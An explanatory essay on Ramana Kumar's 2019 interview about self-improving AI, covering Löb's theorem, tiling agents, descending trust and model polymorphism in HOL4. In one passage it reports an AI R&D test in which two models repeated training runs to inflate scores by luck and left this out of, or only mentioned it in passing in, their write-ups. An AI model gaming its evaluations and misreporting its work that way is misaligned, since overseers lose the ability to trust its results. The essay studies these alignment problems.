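# Ramana Kumar's 2019 interview on self-improving AI and self-referential reasoning

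## What did Ramana Kumar say about self-improving AI in 2019?

An AI system improves itself, in the strict sense, when it changes its own design or builds a more capable system to carry on its work. The safety question is how anyone can know beforehand that the new system will behave safely, when it is built to do things its makers cannot. In March 2019 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funds and publicises work on the risks of powerful technologies, published an interview on this question with Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind.

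Jolene Creighton wrote up the interview in two parts. Creighton's *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (2019) came out on 19 March and covers why Kumar thinks the problem will not go away. Creighton's *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019) followed two days later and covers the logical difficulty that arises when an agent has to vouch for a successor that reasons as it does. Both are articles rather than transcripts. Creighton quotes Kumar within her own explanations, and some of the boldest claims are hers.

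### From verified software to AI safety

Kumar came to the subject from formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program does what it should. His Gates Cambridge scholarship biography, *Ramana Kumar*, lists him as a doctoral scholar from Australia, class of 2011. His dissertation, *Self-compilation and self-verification* (2016), begins with a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. Kumar and his colleagues built a compiler for CakeML, a programming language close to the older Standard ML, and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. They then compiled the compiler with itself, inside the software that had checked the proof, so that the guarantee also covered the compiler's own machine code.

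The interview and the rest of the dissertation use a few terms from logic. A theory T is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The notation T ⊢ φ means that some proof in T ends in the statement φ. T is consistent if there is no φ for which it proves both φ and not-φ. T is sound if everything it proves is true.

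A sound theory must be consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still be wrong. A robot whose only axiom about its surroundings is "the room is empty" will never contradict itself, but it will prove that slamming the door hurts nobody even when someone is standing in the doorway. An inconsistent theory is worse, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the theory would prove every action safe.

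A theorem prover is a program that people use to write such proofs and that checks each step. Kumar used HOL4, one of a family of provers for higher-order logic (HOL), in which statements can range over functions and sets, not just individual objects. In the second half of the dissertation, he applied the compiler work to the core of a theorem prover and proposed as a benchmark that a good prover should be able to verify its own implementation. He wrote that people always end up trusting something, because a prover might be unsound in exactly the way that makes it wrongly approve itself; much the same problem arises when an AI system vouches for its successor.

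The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded the step from provers to agents. Its grant page, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, lists $36,750 for Kumar to build a toy model of agents that reason about their own modifications, using ideas that until then existed only as pen-and-paper proofs. He worked with Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of AI alignment, where Kumar was a research associate. He also attended a workshop at MIRI on self-reference and formal verification in April 2016, according to Revathi Kumar's profile *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016).

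### The argument, step by step

Kumar's advice to other researchers was to "make assumptions explicit", and his own argument is worth taking apart in that spirit.

Kumar first distinguishes self-improvement from training. He grants that ordinary machine learning contains "a kind of self-improvement", because the system gets better at a task or a suite of tasks. In Creighton's paraphrase, this falls short of full self-improvement because the system cannot fundamentally change its own design. A human has to supply new code and a new training algorithm for new skills, new tools or more advanced agents. New skills are a poor marker of the boundary, since large models have picked up many in training that nobody set out to teach them. A better marker is who writes the code and the training algorithm.

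By the end of 2026 humans do much less of that writing. The *Technical primer* of November 2026 from the AI Security Institute, the British government's research body on AI risk, describes AI agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. How close this is to a system redesigning itself depends on the measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Sol got 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still fell short of it. Yet Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines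 Update*, expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Their main evidence is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress runs at about twice its historical pace, with perhaps 80% of the current speed-up due to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress takes roughly a tenfold speed-up of the researchers themselves. These findings are compatible because a tool can make researchers far faster and still fail when it has to carry out a whole project alone. Kumar's distinction still works as a definition, but the human contribution has shrunk from writing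 the new code towards choosing what to try.

Kumar then describes how redesign could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can tackle virtually any problem instead of one speciality. Each version builds a better one, which is in turn better at building. His argument rests on two assumptions he calls "mostly uncontroversial": highly capable agents are possible in principle, and a search can reach them "by a sequence of local improvements". The first is hard to dispute for at least human-level agents if one thinks of human brains as physical systems. The second is stronger, because a designer who accepts only small improvements can get stuck at a design that no small change improves, even if a far better one exists. Evolution did reach human intelligence in small steps, which is some evidence that a path exists, though it had a very long time to find it.

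Neither assumption concerns speed. Suppose the first redesign adds an amount d to a system's ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The system improves forever but never gains more than d + d/2 + d/4 + … = 2d. Suppose instead that every redesign multiplies ability by 1.1. After n redesigns, ability has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ. This is exponential in n, but growth is still slow in calendar time if each redesign takes twice as long as the last. In both examples, every redesign is a local improvement. Creighton, not Kumar, wrote that the process "will quickly lead to an exponential growth" in intelligence. She reports that Kumar considers the scenario entirely plausible, but he doesn't commit to a pace in any of the remarks she quotes.

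Kumar lists several other ways AGI might arrive, including faster hardware, steady progress in existing research areas, and scanning a particular person's brain to make a sped-up copy. Whatever the route, he says, "explicit self-improvement will still be possible for those agents". The word "unavoidable" in Creighton's title depends on this step, which is probably the firmest in the argument, because skilled people do AI research and a system that can do whatever skilled people do can do it too. Creighton goes further than saying self-improvement is possible, though, and calls recursive self-improvement "an innate characteristic of AGI". A system may have the ability to improve itself but lack the computers, the access to its own code, or the permission. A copied brain might even lack the ability at first, since a sped-up copy of a gifted violinist would not know how to improve itself until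 it had studied the subject.

So people will face systems that can modify themselves in ways nobody can predict. Creighton mentions two obvious responses. One is to stop AI systems from producing other AI systems, but Kumar replies that he does not want a solution that works "by forbidding self-improvement". He is stating a preference, which gives no reason to think a ban would fail, and people with other priorities can reject it. Lifland and colleagues do roughly that when they call for a pause, or at least a much slower pace, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers.

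The other response is to permit only changes from a vetted list, such as software updates or extra memory. Kumar thinks that blocking even one specific kind of modification would "require such a deep understanding of what self-improvement involves" that the same understanding would likely be enough to solve the whole problem. He gives no example to support this, but extra memory might serve as one. A planning program with more memory can search further ahead and choose actions that the old version would never have reached, so its behaviour can change even if its code doesn't. Another example might be a rule that lets an agent write ordinary scripts but not build other agents. A long enough script is at some point an agent, so whoever enforces the rule has to decide when a script counts as one.

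Still, engineers often manage with less understanding than this. A cautious list only has to include a few changes that people have checked and can exclude everything else, even many harmless improvements. Kumar's claim is much more convincing for a generous list that keeps most of the benefits of self-improvement, so this step also depends on his aim. People are trying to sort changes anyway. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which set-ups call for stronger safeguards. Those questions are about where to be careful, which is easier to decide than whether a change is safe.

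The remaining option is delegation. Kumar wants an agent that can build another so capable that "we cannot, in advance, directly reason about its safety". The parent, the agent making the modification, must therefore do part of the reasoning, and people must be able "to trust that the parent does that reasoning correctly". This reasoning must cover more than one successor, because a parent's total effects on the world include those of all its descendants. Creighton infers that "we need to understand all possible child agents", which is hard to reconcile with Kumar's premise that we cannot reason about them directly. Kumar and Fallenstein put this better in their 2017 conference slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, where they write that one can reason "only abstractly about a more powerful reasoner". Similarly, a club chess player cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves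 but can predict who will win.

Kumar speaks of delegating "some" of the reasoning, which leaves open how much. People could reserve outside testing for themselves, and a parent AI could rely on trials of its successor instead of proofs. The Epoch AI test is a reason for people to keep much of the work themselves. In that test, both models repeated near-identical training runs so that a useless method would look good by luck, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

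That was a failure of honesty, but Kumar's worry would remain even if every parent were scrupulously honest. The successor may rely on the same kind of reasoning as the parent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently strong, consistent proof system can prove its own consistency. Kumar says this makes it "difficult" for an agent to show that what its successors have proved safe is in fact safe. His sentence comes almost unchanged from the abstract for the FLI grant, which also explains, as Creighton does not, that an inconsistent system could prove any action "safe". Creighton's own gloss, that an AI system cannot use its own reasoning to determine whether that reasoning is good, goes far beyond the theorem.

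### Does "safe" need a meaning first?

Kumar claims that the technical problem is "largely independent of what 'safe' means". People disagree about which outcomes an AI system should bring about, but he argues that a large part of the task is to build an agent that "reliably does something, no matter what that thing is", using a method that keeps working as the agent grows more capable.

His compiler, CakeML, is a natural comparison. It is guaranteed to produce machine code that does what the source program prescribes, even if the programmer wrote the wrong program. One might similarly hope for a theorem that leaves the definition of safety open: for any property S, if the parent acts only when it has a proof of S, then its successors also satisfy S.

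Two years earlier, Kumar had put more weight on working out the specification, an exact statement of what a system must do. He and Fallenstein wrote in their slides, "Proofs are premature: specifications for AI still unclear". Their closing list of what formal methods for AI require begins with "Specifications Needed!"

The two positions are more compatible than they first seem. On the slide about premature proofs, Kumar and Fallenstein add that reasoning about successors is "one area where formal methods could shed light now". Nobody can prove a whole AI system safe without defining S, but work on how a parent passes S on to its successors can start with a stand-in. In the simulated world of their project, "safe" could simply mean that a certain robot survives.

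Leaving S blank has drawbacks, however. S has to be a formula in the language of T, about a world that T can describe, such as a simulated grid but not a hospital. The problem can also be easier or harder depending on what S requires. A parent can check "this robot survives the next move" one action at a time, whereas "people can always switch the system off" concerns the agent's entire future and every successor in it. And a method that passes S on faithfully will also pass on any mistake in S, to successors that are better at acting on it.

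Kumar knew this last difficulty from verification. In his dissertation he splits the correctness of a system into two questions, whether the proof is valid and "did we prove the right thing?" He lists "that the properties you verified mean what you think they do" among the things a user still has to trust. His remark to Creighton is reasonable as an answer to the first question, but it doesn't address the second except through the qualifier "largely".

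Kumar has since worked in a field where much of the specification already exists. In *Verifereum* (2024), a talk to HOL4 users, he presented a project to verify programs that run on Ethereum, a public blockchain that works as a shared computer with fixed rules. He called it "a great domain for verification" because the platform is well specified and the programs are short (longer ones cost more to deploy), control large sums, and are hard to change after release. Even so, in July 2024 he had a mostly complete draft model of Ethereum's virtual machine and was still trying to prove a very simple test.

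## Why can an agent not simply trust a successor that reasons as it does?

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) discusses an operating system that can replace itself with a new version. In the paper's example, "safe" means only that nothing may ever overwrite a certain file. The system has to tell good replacements from bad ones, including replacements cleverer than itself. A natural rule is to require a proof that the replacement is safe.

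### An agent that acts only on proofs

In their 2017 slides, Kumar and Fallenstein build this rule into an agent made of two programs, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester can be arbitrarily complicated, and nobody has to trust it. It takes the agent's observations and proposes an action, together with a proof in T that the action is no worse than some default, such as doing nothing. (For the file, "no worse" can mean that the file stays intact.) The verifier is short and simple. It checks the proof line by line and outputs the action if every line is correct, or the default if not.

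This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small program that people understand can check the output of a large one that they don't. If the suggester has a bug, its faulty proofs fail and the agent falls back on the default. A malicious suggester could still choose the worst action that the proof requirement permits, so the problem of defining "safe" remains. The idea has become more attractive now that language models produce a great deal of code that nobody wants to trust without checking. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin cites progress in both verification and language models when arguing that self-modifying programs should have to attach proofs to their modifications.

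If the suggester proposes an ordinary action, such as saving a report in an empty folder, the proof can trace the write command through a model of the computer and show that the protected file is unchanged. But suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor with the same verifier and a much better suggester. The agent can read the successor's code, but it can't go through the successor's future actions one by one.

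MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that a parent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Vingean reflection is reasoning abstractly about such an agent, without working out its particular actions. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone with an artificial general. Present-day verification might show that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general must run a whole war and will come up with strategies that nobody thought of.

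The principle is slightly too strong as a statement about all successors. If a successor is merely faster, a patient parent could work out any one of its moves. It would have to do so for every situation the successor might meet, though, which would defeat the purpose of building a faster agent. So the parent needs a general argument, and the obvious one goes like this:

1. The successor takes an action only if its verifier has accepted a proof in T that the action is safe. (The default is safe by assumption.)
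2. The verifier accepts only genuine proofs, so T really does prove that each of these actions is safe.
3. Whatever T proves safe is safe.
4. Therefore everything the successor does is safe.

Proving the claims about the verifier is ordinary program verification, much like Kumar's work on CakeML. The argument breaks down at the claim that whatever T proves safe is safe. The parent's verifier accepts only proofs in T, so the parent must prove this claim in T. A statement of the form "if φ is provable in T, then φ" is a reflection principle, and the parent needs one for every statement that a particular action is safe.

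### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T cannot supply what the parent needs. Write □φ for "φ is provable in T", and suppose that T is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true of the natural numbers. The reflection principle for Peano arithmetic is therefore correct, but Peano arithmetic can prove it only in these trivial cases.

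The proof relies on a peculiar sentence ψ, which T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable in T, then φ", or □ψ → φ. A circular sentence like this may look like cheating. But one can code statements and proofs as numbers, and Gödel had shown how to write sentences of arithmetic that refer to their own code. With ψ in hand, the argument takes seven steps:

1. T ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). Since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, any proof of ψ can be turned into a proof of □ψ → φ, and T is strong enough to show this.
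2. T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can carry out. If ψ has a proof, then T can prove that it has one.
3. T ⊢ □ψ → □φ. If ψ is provable, then T proves both □ψ → φ and □ψ, and together these give φ.
4. Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Combined with the previous line, this gives T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
6. T now has a proof of ψ and can check it, so T ⊢ □ψ.
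7. From □ψ → φ and □ψ it follows that T ⊢ φ.

Let φ be "overwriting the protected file is safe". An agent might well adopt the rule "if T proves φ, then φ is true" as an axiom of T. The rule doesn't state that a proof of φ exists, but the seven steps use it to construct one. If ψ were provable, T would prove φ, and by the rule φ would be true. That conditional is ψ itself, so ψ is provable, and therefore so is φ. The verifier finds no error in the proof and lets the agent overwrite the file, whether or not doing so is safe.

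The derivation works for any φ. An agent that adopts the principle for every φ can therefore also prove that overwriting the file is unsafe, so its theory is inconsistent. Restricting the principle to statements of the form "action a is safe" avoids this particular contradiction, but T then proves that every action is safe. The parent needs this restricted principle for its argument about the successor but can't adopt it without that result, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

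Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Kumar cites in the interview, is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves that statement, then T proves 0 = 1. So if T proves its own consistency, T is inconsistent.

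Creighton quotes Kumar as saying that "no sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency". The quotation leaves out the word "consistent". The claim holds only for consistent systems, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own consistency. The slides from two years earlier state this correctly. The omission matters a little because someone might find such a proof reassuring, when it would show that the system is inconsistent.

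An agent can do a good deal to judge its own reasoning, so Creighton's own gloss goes too far. The agent can check any proof it has in front of it. It can search its own theory for contradictions, and finding one would show that the theory is unreliable. It can also prove that weaker theories are reliable, as ordinary set theory does for Peano arithmetic. But it can't have a blanket guarantee for proofs in its own theory that it hasn't seen yet. Löb's theorem allows the guarantee only for statements that the theory already proves, where it is useless because a parent that had already proved an action safe would not need to rely on its successor's proof.

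The obstacle arises even without a redesign. An agent that plans to leave a decision until tomorrow is relying on whatever it will prove then, so to show today that the plan is safe, it needs the same principle about T.

### Tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the difficulty in October 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent tiles if, by its own way of deciding, it approves building successors that decide in the same way, including successors with the same goals. The image is of floor tiles, which fit together in a pattern that can continue indefinitely. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for research partners, says that a set of properties tiles if an agent and a successor that both have those properties will never modify themselves in a way that changes the properties.

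A self-improving agent and its successor need to share only the standard they use for approving actions. The successor can have a faster computer, a better suggester and far more knowledge of the world. If the standard changes, a guarantee about the first successor may not extend to the second, and in Kumar's account the parent agent is responsible for all its descendants.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that the most straightforward tiling agent runs into Löb's theorem. They also found technical workarounds, including the basis for the model polymorphism that Kumar later worked on. By their own account, these workarounds only partly address the underlying puzzle. Their agents mostly operate in deterministic worlds, and the extension to probabilities and expected utility is very crude. They left open what standard a self-modifying agent should use when it must act on probabilities.

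That is a large gap, since hardly any real decision comes with a proof that it will turn out well. MIRI grants that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. It is less clear how far the obstacle extends beyond that model. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* reports that many of the difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics, whereas Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

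### Descending trust

The parent may not need to prove the reflection principle. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that any agent that acts on its proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this. That belief should extend to proofs in the same logic from any other agent, which would remove the obstacle.

I think this is right about proofs the parent has already received. The successor's proofs don't exist yet when the parent decides whether to build it, so the parent needs the belief as a premise about all of them in advance. Designers could add that premise as an extra axiom. The parent would then reason in a stronger theory, T plus the axiom, and could approve a successor that reasons in T alone. But if the successor is to have the axiom too, the parent needs a premise about proofs in the stronger theory, and Löb's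 theorem applies to that theory just as it did to T.

Still, designers can add such axioms many times over. Let T₀ be a sound theory, such as Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on up to T₁₀₀. All these theories are sound, because each step adds only true axioms. None of them contains a reflection principle for itself, so they avoid the inconsistency that Löb's theorem would otherwise imply. Kumar and Fallenstein call this "descending trust" and list it among their partial solutions. A parent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₉₉, which can approve one that acts on proofs in T₉₈, and so on.

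Sequences of this kind are much older than the problem of self-improving AI. Fallenstein and Kumar trace them to the logicians Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman, and they built a version of one step in the theorem prover HOL4. They formalised a copy of higher-order logic inside the prover and showed that what the copy proves is true. They had to assume the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that standard set theory can't prove there is one. Proofs in the inner copy may not use that assumption. Trusting inner proofs that assume n nested cardinals of this kind requires assuming n + 1 in the outer logic.

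Descending trust is flawed as a design for an agent because the chain of trusted successors eventually ends. The hundredth successor reasons in T₀ and can't approve another agent like itself. Starting with T_ω, a single theory that combines all the numbered ones, doesn't help, because the first successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, which leaves only finitely many steps. The same happens from any higher starting point, because no sequence of ordinals (the numbers that extend counting past infinity) can decrease forever.

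Each successor also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent. The hydra game is an example of what a weaker theory can't prove. A player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows copies of some of its remaining branches after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ can prove the general result, given a reflection principle that covers statements about all numbers at once, because it proves that T₀ has a proof for each height and that the conclusions of those proofs are true. If an action's safety depended on the general result, the parent's verifier would accept a proof of that result, but a successor working in T₀ could never find one and would be left with the default.

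I doubt that either flaw would matter for an agent guarding a file. Few everyday actions depend on facts about hydras, and designers who worry about running out could start with an index of a trillion. Descending trust fails more seriously when agents have to rely on each other. Kumar and Fallenstein point out that an AI system may depend on its peers as well as its successors. Two agents that both reason in T₁₀₀ can't approve each other's reasoning this way. If one of them moves down to T₉₉, the other can rely on it, but it still can't rely on the other.

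Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried running the chain upwards instead, with theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, each containing a reflection principle for the next. The simplest version is inconsistent. All the theories have the same form, so raising every index in a U₀ proof by one turns it into a U₁ proof. U₀ can prove this, and it also proves that whatever U₁ proves is true, so it has a reflection principle for itself.

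In their repair, Uₙ contains the reflection principle for Uₙ₊₁ only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, U₀ can prove this condition for any particular n by calculation, but not for all n at once, so the trick of raising every index no longer works. An agent can now approve a successor whose theory is no weaker in the relevant sense, and the chain never ends.

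The drawback is that U₀ proves something false. It can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n, so it also proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF contains a contradiction. Almost no mathematician believes this. Like the robot whose only axiom was that the room is empty, U₀ is consistent but wrong, although its mistake is about set theory and may never hurt anyone.

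## How does model polymorphism work, and how far did the attempt to build it get?

Kumar chose to build model polymorphism, which holds every successor to the same proof requirement as its parent. The trusted successors don't run out. The approach requires an assumption about very large infinite sets, but not a belief that set theory is contradictory. In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar turned the idea into theorems that a computer could check. Much of their effort went into the preliminary problem of getting a logic to reason about a copy of itself.

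### A logic inside a logic

Fallenstein and Kumar work in the ordinary logic of the HOL4 prover, which they call outer HOL. Within it they use inner HOL, a copy of the same logic whose statements are data. In outer HOL, "Suc x" is a number, the one after x. In inner HOL it is a small tree of symbols, with "Suc" on one branch and "x" on the other. Outer HOL can prove facts about such trees, for instance that a particular tree can be derived using the inference rules. Similarly, an English grammar book can discuss an English sentence without asserting it.

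The aim is a theorem in outer HOL of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". A model of inner HOL gives each of its symbols a meaning. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already proved half of what was needed in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, where they showed that inner HOL is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true in all its models.

That only helps if one of the models is the right one. Suppose inner HOL proves "robot 7 is safe". In some model "robot 7" might denote the number 7 and "safe" might mean "odd", and the theorem would then be a fact about arithmetic.

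Fallenstein and Kumar therefore build a model in which each symbol keeps its outer meaning. They take a type called µ, large enough to act as a universe of sets, and copy the objects of outer HOL into it so that different objects get different copies. Their program then works through a statement from its smallest parts up. For example, when x is 4, the inner "x" in "Suc x" denotes the copy of 4 and the inner "Suc" denotes the copy of the successor function, so the whole expression denotes the copy of 5. The program ends with a proof that the full statement is true in the model exactly when it is true outside. Together with soundness, this gives the reflection principle.

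The program can do this for any statement that doesn't mention µ, including false ones. For 0 = 1, the result amounts to a proof that inner HOL is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem outer HOL must include an assumption that inner HOL lacks.

The extra assumption is that the size of µ is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is an uncountable size that can't be reached from smaller sets in either of two ways. Taking all the subsets of a smaller set gives a set that is still smaller than the cardinal. So does combining smaller sets, as long as the number of sets is also smaller than the cardinal. Similarly, taking all the subsets of a finite set, or combining finitely many finite sets, never gives an infinite set. A model of HOL needs less than this, but Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to tie their work to an assumption that set theorists already knew.

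According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, the most important difficulties that the earlier theory had not revealed came from HOL's polymorphism, its ability to use one definition at many types. A single definition of "list" covers lists of numbers, lists of lists of numbers, and so on without end. A model must interpret the definition correctly at every type that matters, so the program handles only the finitely many types that appear in the statement at hand. Fallenstein had expected such surprises and thought that people who studied only the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering would be hard.

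### Making the principle repeat

One use of the principle is not enough for a system that will replace itself many times. Inner HOL can't make the same assumption about µ, because a copy of µ would then have to be smaller than µ. Giving inner HOL a smaller inaccessible cardinal brings back descending trust.

Fallenstein and Kumar's way out is to leave the number of cardinals unspecified. They use two definitions, with t standing for any whole number:

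- Safe t v means that system v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Safe 0 v covers only v's own behaviour up to the moment someone replaces it.
- LCA t means, in effect, that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals nested one below another. (LCA is short for "large-cardinal assumption".) LCA 0 requires no inaccessible cardinal at all, only that µ has room for HOL's basic infinite type.

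A system may install a new version v only if it has a proof in inner HOL of this requirement:

For every t, LCA t implies Safe t v.

Fallenstein and Kumar then prove the following reflection principle in outer HOL:

If inner HOL proves that, for every t, LCA t implies Safe t v, then, for every t, LCA (t + 1) implies Safe t v.

The conclusion is slightly weaker than the statement proved in inner HOL, because it needs one more cardinal for the same number of safe updates. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns only principles that lead from "φ is provable" to φ itself.

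The extra cardinal is not a problem, because each update also leaves one fewer update that has to be safe. For example, the operating system that must never overwrite a certain file might start as v₀, which installs v₁, which installs v₂, which installs v₃. The designers have checked v₀'s own behaviour and want to show Safe 3 v₀, assuming LCA 3.

1. LCA 3 gives Safe 3 v₀. The system v₀ installs v₁ only with a proof of the requirement for v₁. By the reflection principle with t = 2, LCA 3 then implies Safe 2 v₁. The same goes for any other version that v₀ might have installed, so v₀ is safe for three updates.
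2. LCA 2 gives Safe 2 v₁. Whoever wrote the proof about v₁ had to cover the case t = 2, in which they could assume LCA 2. They knew that v₁ would demand the same kind of proof about v₂. The reflection principle with t = 1 therefore gave them Safe 1 v₂.
3. LCA 1 gives Safe 1 v₂. In the proof about v₂, the author could assume LCA 1 in the case t = 1, and the principle with t = 0 gave Safe 0 v₃.
4. LCA 0 gives Safe 0 v₃. In the case t = 0, the proof about v₃ only has to show that v₃ leaves the file alone until someone replaces it. This is ordinary program verification and uses no reflection.

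The designers carry out only the argument about v₀. Safe 2 v₁ already covers v₂ and v₃, and the other lines show how the later proofs can exist.

Writing those proofs doesn't require knowing how many updates remain. A proof about v covers t = 0 by checking v's own behaviour, and covers any larger t by applying the reflection principle to whatever v might install. The same two-part argument works for v₁, v₂ and v₃, and v₃ can require it of v₄. Under descending trust, by contrast, each version's rule has to name a weaker theory than the last. Model polymorphism also has a descending number, but it is a variable inside the proofs, not a fixed limit in any version's rule. The method is called model polymorphism because the proof uses a slightly different model of inner HOL for each value of t.

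Since t can be any number, the guarantee holds indefinitely. If some future version were going to overwrite the file, it would do so after a definite number of updates, say 5,000, and Safe 5,000 v₀ rules that out. The argument works for harms that happen at a particular moment, but not for a goal without a deadline, such as eventually finishing a bridge, because a system can put off the work at every step without ever failing within the first t steps.

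The designers of v₀ still have to assume LCA t for every t, and nothing inside the system can remove that need. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a Mahlo cardinal would be more than enough to justify this assumption. A Mahlo cardinal is a strongly inaccessible cardinal so large that the number of strongly inaccessible cardinals below it equals its own size. Set theorists often work with Mahlo cardinals, although no one can prove from the usual axioms that any exist. If the assumption contained a contradiction, the guarantee would be worthless, but a mistake in the definition of "safe" seems much more likely to cause the loss of the file.

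In the 2019 interview, Creighton explains all this in one sentence, which says that model polymorphism doesn't require a proof that an action is safe in all future cases, only for "an arbitrary number of steps" that is "kept abstracted from the proof system". Creighton is right that the number is arbitrary. But a proof for an arbitrary number of steps covers every number, so the method doesn't settle for less safety, although the contrast with "all future use cases" suggests that it does. The number also isn't hidden from the proof system, because it appears in the proof as the variable t. The sentence also omits the cardinals, without which the principle could not be applied repeatedly.

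### The Botworld agent

The 2015 paper contains a reflection principle but no agent that uses it. The project funded by the Future of Life Institute was supposed to build one in a simulated world called Botworld. MIRI's *Botworld*, the software's public code page, describes it as a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change by fixed rules at every tick. Robots on the grid can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. In the classical picture of AI, an agent receives observations and sends out actions from outside the world it acts on. A Botworld robot's program is part of the world, so rewriting that program is an ordinary event in it, and one can state theorems about that event.

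In January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein described the task as building a Botworld agent that can modify itself into a provably safe agent of the same overall design, the suggester-verifier. Besides keeping a certain robot alive, the agent could raise a minimum score over time.

By then they had a formal model of Botworld and a design for the suggester-verifier, and had proved part of its correctness. The library for model polymorphism and Candle, a theorem prover that runs on CakeML, were still in progress. The agent's proofs were to use Candle's logic.

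One of the two main difficulties was running a program from within a program. The trusted part of the agent has to run the suggester before it can check the suggester's proof. Kumar and Fallenstein did this by pasting the suggester's code into the agent's own, which makes a new combined program for every new suggester. The alternative was a command, usually called "eval", that executes code given to it as data. Proving anything about an agent that uses eval requires an exact specification of what the command does with code that nobody has written yet, and a compiler proven to follow that specification. In 2017 both were still research problems.

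The other difficulty was how long reflection took. To prove anything about Botworld, a suggester needs the rules of Botworld, the scoring function and the machinery of model polymorphism as definitions in the inner logic. The running time of the 2015 library grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein had started on a second library that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms. This needs care, because the 2015 library did not let users add axioms on the ground that new axioms are not sound in general.

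Kumar estimated that finishing the agent would take four person-years, on top of more than 25 that had already gone into the prerequisites. According to the slides' conclusion, the agent "looks possible, but with more effort than anticipated". The whole grant, spread over four person-years, would have paid about $9,000 per person-year.

Kumar's account to Creighton two years later fits this. He calls proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection "a massive undertaking" and says the team built "a lot of the requisite infrastructure" and learned what a prototype would take. They did not build the prototype itself, which a reader could easily miss. Kumar and Fallenstein had promised a toy model of agents, and by that standard the project fell short. It did better on the two questions in their slides. They had a fairly precise answer to how hard the implementation would be, but whether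 all the details would work out remained open, because only a finished proof can settle that.

### After the project

There seems to be no public report that anyone finished the Botworld agent, but two of the missing tools now exist, and Kumar helped build both.

One is Candle, a close copy of an established theorem prover called HOL Light. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes the completed prover and a proof that it accepts only true theorems. The proof extends to the machine code that the computer runs. An agent of Kumar's design needs a prover verified in this way.

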